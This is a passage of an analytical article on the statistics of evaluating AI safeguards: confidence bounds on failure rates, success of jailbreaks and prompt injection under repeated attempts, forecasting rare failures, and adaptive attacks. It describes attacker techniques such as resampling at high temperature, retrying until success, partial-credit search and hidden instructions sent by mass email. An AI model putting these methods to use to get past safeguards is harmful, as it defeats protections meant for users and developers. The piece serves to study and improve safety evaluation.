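The upper bound is also not a best estimate, and using it as one can understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she was really ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. If the false alarm rate were zero, as observed, she would certainly be ill. If it were the rule of three's upper bound, the chance would be 1.8%. Winkler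 and colleagues used the data and expert advice to estimate the rate at 1 in 14,000, which put the chance at 5.3%. The supposedly cautious bound therefore understated the danger to Casey by almost a factor of three. Similarly, a company deciding whether to ban a user whose message set off a filter will underestimate the chance that the user is an attacker if it uses the upper bound on false alarms.

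### When some attacks succeed

Most real tests have some failures. The usual way to put error bars on a failure rate is the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

This formula works well for large samples with rates near one half, but badly for good safeguards, because their failure rates are close to zero. If no attack succeeds, r and the standard error are both 0. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the filter never fails, even if only three attacks were tried.

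Two better methods are about a century old. The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound. It includes every failure rate that would not make the observed number of failures surprisingly high or low, allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate failure rate instead of using only the observed one. A candidate rate of 3% gives a standard error above zero even if the filter blocked everything in the test, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point.

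| Successful attacks out of 100 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

(The upper limit for zero failures is 3.6% here rather than 3.0% because the interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end.)

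Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much the choice of interval matters in small evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated thousands of tests with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well even in much smaller tests.

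The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and it is far larger for a good safeguard. If a filter fails 1% of the time, a test of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of finding no failures. When that happens, the interval shrinks to the single point 0% and misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

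Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which tends to be wider than necessary. There is still a good argument for using Clopper-Pearson for safety claims. It guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, and an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that misses a dangerous failure rate.

Each failure increases the number of attacks needed to support a claim. To claim that a filter fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 attacks if none succeed, 473 if one does and 628 if two do. Discarding a batch because it contains a failure and starting again is the same kind of selection as picking a showcase example. If a filter fails 2% of the time, a tester who runs five batches of 100 random attacks has about a 51% chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. The tester has to set the number of attacks in advance and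 count every failure.

### Comparing two safeguards

Developers often claim only that a new safeguard is better than an old one. Showing this can take more data than measuring the new safeguard alone, because the measurements of both safeguards contain random error.

Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks on each of two filters, using different attacks for each, and about half succeed. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. The difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But if the true difference is exactly 20 points, the observed difference will be smaller than that about half the time. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 28 points, for the test to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it.

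A new filter could therefore cut the attack success rate from 60% to 40%, a big improvement, and this test would miss it about half the time. Reliably detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390 attacks on each filter, and a gap of 5 points takes about 1,600. If the failure rates are low, detecting an improvement that matters takes even more data. For example, showing that a new filter has halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 attacks on each filter.

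Many published tests are much smaller. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual collections of jailbreak prompts contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use only part of one. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. Even with 150 prompts, an observed success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%.

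Beyer and colleagues also reanalyzed the comparison behind OpenAI's claim that its model o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at not refusing harmless ones. They estimated from OpenAI's chart that, on a public set of 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. On a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon, o1 correctly answered 232 and Claude 222. That difference was not statistically significant, so these two public sets alone did not support the full claim. OpenAI also had larger internal test sets, and Beyer and colleagues think the overall finding was sound.

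But their test treats the two models' results as independent, even though both models answered the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing such models prompt by prompt, because an especially confusing prompt will tend to trip up both and its effect cancels out. On the harmless prompts, o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. If Claude also made all 18 of o1's mistakes, the models differed on only ten prompts, and o1 did better on all of them. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If the models made no mistakes in common, they differed on 46 prompts, which split 28 to 18, and that could easily be luck. The totals fit either case, so developers who publish only totals leave out information that could settle whether one safeguard is better than another.

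### Many versions of one request

All of these calculations count independent attacks. But testers often make a small set of requests look larger by rewording each one several times.

Suppose a tester writes 30 harmful requests, has a program paraphrase each of them in ten ways, and finds that a filter blocks all 300 prompts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% if the 300 trials are independent. But if the filter treats all the paraphrases of a request alike, the tester has run only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

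The truth is usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, which uses a number ρ (the Greek letter rho) to measure how similar the results are within a group. If ρ is 0, paraphrases of one request are as independent as unrelated requests. If ρ is 1, they always succeed or fail together. With m prompts in each group, the effective number of independent trials is roughly:

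n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| ρ | Effective trials out of 300 | Approximate upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.74 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

More paraphrases don't help much. If ρ is 0.5, even a million paraphrases of each of the 30 requests would give no more information than 60 independent trials. Writing 31 new requests would help more.

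The 0.74 in the table comes from a measurement on school mathematics problems, not jailbreaks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used a problem set in which each template has many versions with different details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. Ordinary 95% intervals did not account for this extra variation, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

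The effect was much weaker in a set of programming tasks, where tasks from the same software project had a typical ρ of only about 0.04. The right value therefore depends on the material, and a value measured on mathematics templates may not hold for jailbreak prompts. Bassani and Sanchez's results suggest that ρ is below 1 for at least some rewordings. Llama Guard 3 8B missed at most 13% of prompts with any single type of typing error but missed 20% with at least one of the types, so it missed some prompts with one type of error but caught them with another.

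A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because identical results don't show whether paraphrases tend to fail together. The tester has to estimate it from other data, such as an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded. Qiu found that estimates from earlier data worked well for the mathematics problems, and widening the intervals accordingly restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%.

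Large totals in jailbreak studies can come from a small number of prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defenses on six models and collected 13,800 results, all from 100 jailbreak prompts. One defense, a filter that looks for statistically odd text, detected nothing in 3,000 results. If these were independent trials, the filter's detection rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%. But they came from at most 100 different prompts, so the data support an upper limit of only about 3%. The filter is useless against such prompts either way. But if a filter had blocked everything in 3,000 results from the same 100 prompts, the difference between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 3% would matter a lot.

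The relevant number of trials also depends on what the tester wants to generalize about. Anthropic's partner combined its requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, none of which worked. For a claim about jailbreak techniques, that is 30 trials, however many requests it used. Even if the partner had picked the 30 at random from all the techniques in circulation, the result would be compatible with nearly one in ten of the others working. Repeating the same prompt adds even less variety, though it can show whether the safeguard sometimes fails by chance.

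### Very rare failures

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software should have to meet numerical targets too. They also point out that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

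Demonstrating that level of reliability by testing can be infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion would take three billion missions without a failure, or about three times as much testing.

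Some engineers hoped to get around this by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers fix its bugs, and a reliability growth model projects that trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% after six fixes. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

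Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures increased less than fourfold. Testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

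AI safeguards are easier to test than flight software, because each test of a chat filter takes only a moment and testers can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that testing could demonstrate such low failure rates for a system that handles one input a day if each test took a tenth of a second. A safeguard may also not need to be as reliable as an aircraft. The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people attack the safeguard and how much harm one successful attack could do. A well-funded developer can run enough trials to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% or even 0.01%.

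The supply of different attacks limits how well testers can measure failure rates as low as one in a billion. A program could generate three billion prompts, but most would be variations on a much smaller number of ideas, so the effective sample would be far smaller than three billion. A person or program would also have to judge whether each answer was harmful, and even very rare scoring errors would outnumber the real failures.

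Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers need a long run without failures afterwards before they can trust it. Retraining a filter to block a newly discovered jailbreak carries the same risk, because it may change how the filter treats other prompts. If the developer retrains the filter until it blocks every attack in a test, the filter is tuned to that test, so any claim about its failure rate needs a new random sample of attacks.

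### Attackers don't draw at random

Everything so far assumes that the tester draws attacks at random from those the safeguard will face. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and hardly ever at another because it is used differently. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

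Users of ordinary software don't usually try to make it crash, but attackers try to defeat a safeguard and can change what they send in response to it. Suppose a filter blocks 3,000 attacks drawn at random from last month's log. The tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the attacks in that log would get through. If next month's attackers send the same mix of attacks, the bound will still hold. But if one attack in 2,000 works and somebody finds it, they can use it every time and share it. The filter's failure rate could then rise from 0.05% to nearly 100% without any change to the filter. The bound is therefore not enough to support a strict claim of robustness, because it limits the average over the log and the claim is about the worst attack anyone could find.

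If the 2,000 failed submissions to the private contest to break Fable 5's safeguards had been independent random draws, the rule of three would put the safeguards' failure rate below 0.15%. Yet the UK AI Security Institute's testers had a working jailbreak within hours. The two results would be compatible even if the testers and contestants had the same goals, because the 0.15% bound would apply only to attacks like the ones the contestants submitted.

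## What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker who gets a refusal can send the same request again. This sometimes works even if the attacker has learned nothing from the refusal, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

### One refusal is one draw

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it pick unlikely tokens more often.

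Suppose a pupil asks the mathematics tutor for the answer to question 7, and the tutor has a 99% chance of giving only a hint and a 1% chance of giving the answer. A teacher who tries this message once will almost certainly see a hint, but a pupil who keeps sending it all evening will probably get the answer.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker's chance of at least one success therefore has the same formula as a presenter's chance of finding a blocked attack to show:

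1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The calculation behind the zero-failure bound also shows that the attacker has a 95% chance of getting through within 299 attempts.

The attack success rate at k (ASR@k) is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves at least once in k attempts per goal. ASR@1 is the rate with a single attempt.

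### Why ASR@1 doesn't determine ASR@k

Two safeguards could both have an ASR@1 of 10% but respond differently to repeated attempts. The first fails every time on a tenth of harmful requests and never fails on the rest. Trying again doesn't help the attacker, so its ASR@100 is still 10%. The second fails 10% of the time on every request, so its ASR@100 is over 99.9%.

If ASR@1 is r and repeated attempts at a request are independent, ASR@k is between r and 1 − (1 − r)^k. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests. If that figure comes from one attempt at each request, the rate after ten attempts could be from 8.5% to 59%.

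Real safeguards fall in between, because some attacks are much more likely to work than others. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured this by generating 384 attacks on an application built with GPT-4o and running each one 50 times with identical wording. Many of the attacks almost never worked, but others succeeded more often, at widely varying rates. An attack that works half the time and one that works 2% of the time can look identical in a test that runs each once.

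Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own success probability, θ, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, many requests have success probabilities very close to zero.

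A request with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive:

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is very close to N^(−α), so:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

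Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, and these values make a good example. The average success probability is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69, and 1,000^(−0.4) is 0.063, so about 11% of requests survive 1,000 attempts and ASR@1000 is about 89%. The table compares this with a safeguard that has the same ASR@1 but is equally likely to fail on every request. (The approximation is poor for very small N, so the table uses the exact expression.)

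| Attempts at each request | ASR if every request has the same 9.1% chance | ASR if chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 96% |

Variation between requests slows the attacker down. The easy requests fall in the first few attempts, and the attacker then spends most of the effort on stubborn ones. In this example, ten times as many attempts cut the number of surviving requests by a factor of only 10^0.4, or 2.5. A larger α would mean fewer stubborn requests and faster progress for the attacker. (Feng and colleagues say the reverse in one passage, but their formula gives this result.)

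The slower growth should give developers little reassurance. This safeguard blocks 91% of single attempts, but an attacker who automates enough retries would still get past it on nearly nine requests in ten.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts at each. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and ran three attack methods against two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Two different judges scored the replies, making twelve combinations of method, model and judge.

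The obvious way to estimate the chance that a request succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts is to measure its success rate, p, over 100 attempts and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^1000. If a request never succeeds in the test, this method puts its chance of success at zero, however many attempts are made. But a request with a true success probability of 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and a 95% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. On average, the method's estimates were off from the true ASR@1000 by 12.04 percentage points.

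Feng and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the successes for all the requests together. They then start from the measured ASR@100 and use the fitted α to extend it:

ASR@1000 ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1,000)^α

The average error fell to 1.66 points. In one combination, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The obvious method predicted 77.2% and the new one 89.4%. The new method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. It predicted from 200 attempts per request that one attack on Llama 3.1 8B would reach 95% of its goals after 466 attempts. The true number was 484.

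This is a big improvement, but nine of the twelve predictions were still too low, so they understate the risk. The worst prediction was 82.5%, against a true rate of 88.6%. The fitted numbers also apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests used to fit them, so a developer who fits α on HarmBench has not learned how well the same model would resist attacks that ask about biology.

The experiments also showed that which attack is more dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to append to harmful requests, did better on the first attempt than a method that randomly changes spelling and capitalization. The random method had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random method had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to one of the judges.

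An attack that succeeds more often on the first attempt can be less successful over repeated attempts. Suppose one attack always works on 20% of requests and never works on the others, while a second has a 5% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the request. With one attempt per request, the first is four times as successful. After 15 attempts, its success rate is still 20%, while the second attack's is 54%. A developer who ranked attacks by ASR@1 and defended only against the first would remain exposed to the attack that is more successful when attackers try repeatedly.

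### Comparing one attempt with 392

Researchers have sometimes compared attack success rates based on very different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreak method against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method.

The established method refined its attack on each request over 500 steps, but the researchers then generated only one reply with the final version. The new method did not change the request and instead varied the settings that control how the model samples its output. It generated eight replies with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. The established method's 31% is therefore close to an ASR@1, while the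 new method's 89% is close to an ASR@392.

If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The new method may still be better than the old one, but those two numbers don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that uses the established method's best result from 392 of the 500 versions it produced along the way.

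They also reran the experiment to test whether the settings mattered. Changing them barely affected the success rate of single replies, which was about 20% for most settings. But when they counted the best of 49 replies, the success rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but raised others from practically no chance to a small one. This helps an attacker who can keep trying. A request whose chance per attempt drops from 50% to 40% will still almost certainly succeed within 49 attempts, while one whose chance rises from 0% to 3% now has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

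In their last test, Chouldechova and colleagues examined whether elaborate jailbreaks are needed at all. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods with a baseline of sending the original requests unchanged. Each method got about 50 attempts, but the baseline got only one, and its success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unchanged requests 50 attempts each, the rate rose to 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

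The 83% came from a temperature of 2.0, which is very high and which someone using an ordinary chat window usually can't set. The two studies also used different judges, and a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes would report a 39% success rate after 50 attempts per request, even if the model always refused. Some of the requests weren't clearly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Despite these problems, the original comparison is still unfair, because it gave the jailbreaks about 50 times as many chances as the baseline.

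An attack success rate (ASR) cannot be interpreted unless the tester states the number of attempts behind it. A 60% ASR could describe a safeguard that fails on most attempts, or one that fails on less than 1% of attempts but faces an attacker who tries 100 times. Readers also need to know whether the attacker repeated one message or varied it, because this affects the chance of success.

Reporting results for several values of k takes little extra work. Suppose a tester makes n attempts at a request and c of them succeed. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from those n include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 5 successes in 100 attempts, this gives 42% for k = 10. Averaging over all the requests gives ASR@10, and the same data give every other value up to ASR@100. For k above 100, the tester has to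 extrapolate, as Feng and colleagues do.

### Forecasting rare failures in a large deployment

Developers also face repetition when no single attacker is especially persistent, because a popular model handles billions of queries a day, while a test might contain a few hundred. Feng and colleagues predict how many requests will succeed after many attempts at each. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how dangerous the worst query will be among many different ones.

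A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the harmful behavior. A query that the model refused once can still have a probability of 0.1%, and that number is much more informative than the refusal. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies and counting the harmful ones. Computing the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer requires much less computation, but it misses other wordings of that answer.

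Next, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, and keep only the ten highest scores. In a test of 900 queries, the highest score represents a 1 in 900 query and the tenth highest represents a 1 in 90 query. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that under fairly general conditions these scores will fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the rarity they care about.

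Suppose the fitted line gives a score of −2.2 for a 1-in-90 query and −1.8 for a 1-in-900 query. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.4, so a 1-in-90,000 query should score −1.0. When these scores are converted back to probabilities, the worst of the 900 test queries produces a harmful reply about 0.24% of the time, and the worst of 90,000 should do so about 6.6% of the time. A developer who tried each of the 900 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

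Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could check their forecasts against the actual risk. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's risk were that close. About a third were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

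Most of these tests used the measure that requires less computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work on more than half of attempts.

An error of a factor of ten is too large for a precise claim about a safeguard, since the true figure behind a forecast of 1% could be 0.1% or 10%. A developer can still use such a forecast to see that a model with no failures in testing will probably have some after launch. The line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual queries in the test can tilt it.

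Small risks also add up across queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 86%, even though no single query is a jailbreak in any useful sense.

The forecasts assume that users don't adapt, and that queries after launch come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that developers could draw their test queries from past usage or a small trial release. The assumption is fairly reasonable for ordinary users but much weaker for attackers, who can reuse and share any query that works.

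### What system cards report

For some of its prompt injection tests, Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was an early example. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The rate after 100 attempts was about 13 times the rate after one, though much lower than the 99% expected if every attack had been equally likely to work.

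The results also depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

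Newer models do much better on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives these figures for 37 scenarios, using attacks that people had submitted to public contests:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the public versions of the other developers' models, which may include extra safeguards.

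These attacks form a static test set, and Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, did far better. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. The card reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did (ASR@200). This table shows results for the stronger of two versions of Shade, with and without probes meant to detect injected instructions. All models had reasoning switched on.

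| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The Opus 5 row is the most striking, because the probes cut the success rate per attempt by four fifths but Shade still broke every scenario. The per-attempt rate matters most to a user who comes across a single malicious web page, while the scenario result matters most to a company targeted by a determined attacker.

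The Fable 5.1 row includes replies from the older Opus 4.8, because a cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to that model. Every successful attack without probes came through a reply from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. The two successes were in different scenarios, so at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 2 of the 14 scenarios, which gives an ASR@200 of 14%. Someone could quote either number as the attack success rate. In a separate browser test with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, no attack got past Anthropic's full set of safeguards, though the attacks had been developed against the older Opus 4.7.

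These figures are already a little old. Opus 5.5's system card came out three weeks after Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reported. Anthropic then launched an upgraded Fable in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What limits repetition

Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they plan to attack, and repeated attempts raise their risk of detection. The ASR@k formulas leave out this risk because they include no penalty for failed attempts.

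A rate limit changes the result the least. If a service allows 50 messages an hour, 392 attempts take about eight hours. The delay may discourage a casual user, but it doesn't change the attacker's chance of success after 392 attempts.

Banning accounts can help much more. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned first. An attacker who keeps trying then has a 1 in 6 chance of succeeding before losing the account, because a ban is five times as likely as a success. Without bans, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. An attacker who can open ten accounts still has an 84% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. A test with bans switched off, like the UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, overstates what an attacker could do with one account.

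Bans do much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company. The attacker can send 10,000 people one email each, all containing the same hidden instruction. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, about ten would work. Each user would see at most one suspicious email, although the company could still spot the pattern by comparing activity across accounts.

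Attempts can also be correlated. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a message blocked by an input filter achieves nothing. An output filter does give the attacker another chance, because the model may write a different reply, but the filter may catch every useful reply. Correlation makes an attacker's repeated attempts less useful, just as it does a tester's paraphrases. The Beta model allows for requests that rarely succeed however often they are repeated, but it still assumes that each request's chance of success stays fixed across attempts. An attacker who uses each refusal to revise the next attempt can raise that chance, and may need far fewer attempts than the model predicts.

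## Attackers who design around the defense

Resending the same message is the crudest way to use a second attempt. The mathematics tutor that withholds every numeral could block the same request a thousand times in a row, then give the answer the first time a pupil asks for it in words. The thousand blocked attempts would not help predict whether the reworded request would succeed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

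The cryptographers' rule of relying only on a secret key comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an essay on military ciphers by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. The rule is practical because an army can change a key overnight but can't quickly replace a system that thousands of officers have learned, and the enemy will eventually capture a manual.

The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, because attackers can learn their designs in many ways. Researchers publish them, companies describe them in system cards, and anyone can download and study an open guardrail model. Attackers can also infer a good deal about a design from which messages the system blocks. And many safeguards have nothing like a secret key that the defender could change once attackers learn the design.

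Another reason to test against a well-informed attacker is that such an attacker can do anything a less-informed one can. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the defense exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of defense it is and how the developers trained it, but doesn't have a copy. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the defense, including its parameters. A defense that withstands the best possible attack with perfect knowledge will therefore withstand all three attackers. If a defense has withstood only the zero-knowledge attacker, it may be useless against an attacker who knows it exists.

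Testers can only use the best attack they find, which may be much weaker than the best possible one. Several of the defenses described below looked robust because testers stopped searching too soon.

### How an adaptive attack searches

Nasr and colleagues point out that most adaptive attacks on language models repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and uses them to guide the next round of proposals. The steps are the same whether the attacker is a person or a program making thousands of attempts.

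The hard part for an attacker is often scoring attempts by how close they come to working. Someone trying to open a lock with four dials of ten digits each may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, 40 turns are enough. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded has no clicks to go by, so the search is little better than guessing.

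Testers therefore try to give partial credit. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden text could make an AI agent use a particular software tool with particular settings. An attempt earned 0.4 points if the agent used the right tool, and up to 0.6 more depending on how many settings were correct. Only a score above 0.99 counted as a successful attack, but an attempt that scored 0.6 was worth refining.

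### Ten detectors of altered images

Researchers learned most of these lessons on image classifiers. In the early 2010s, they discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. In one well-known case, a classifier labeled a slightly altered photo of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

Programs usually find adversarial examples by following a gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The program changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error, computes a new gradient and repeats.

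By 2017, attempts to make classifiers correctly label deliberately altered images had mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each method, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images.

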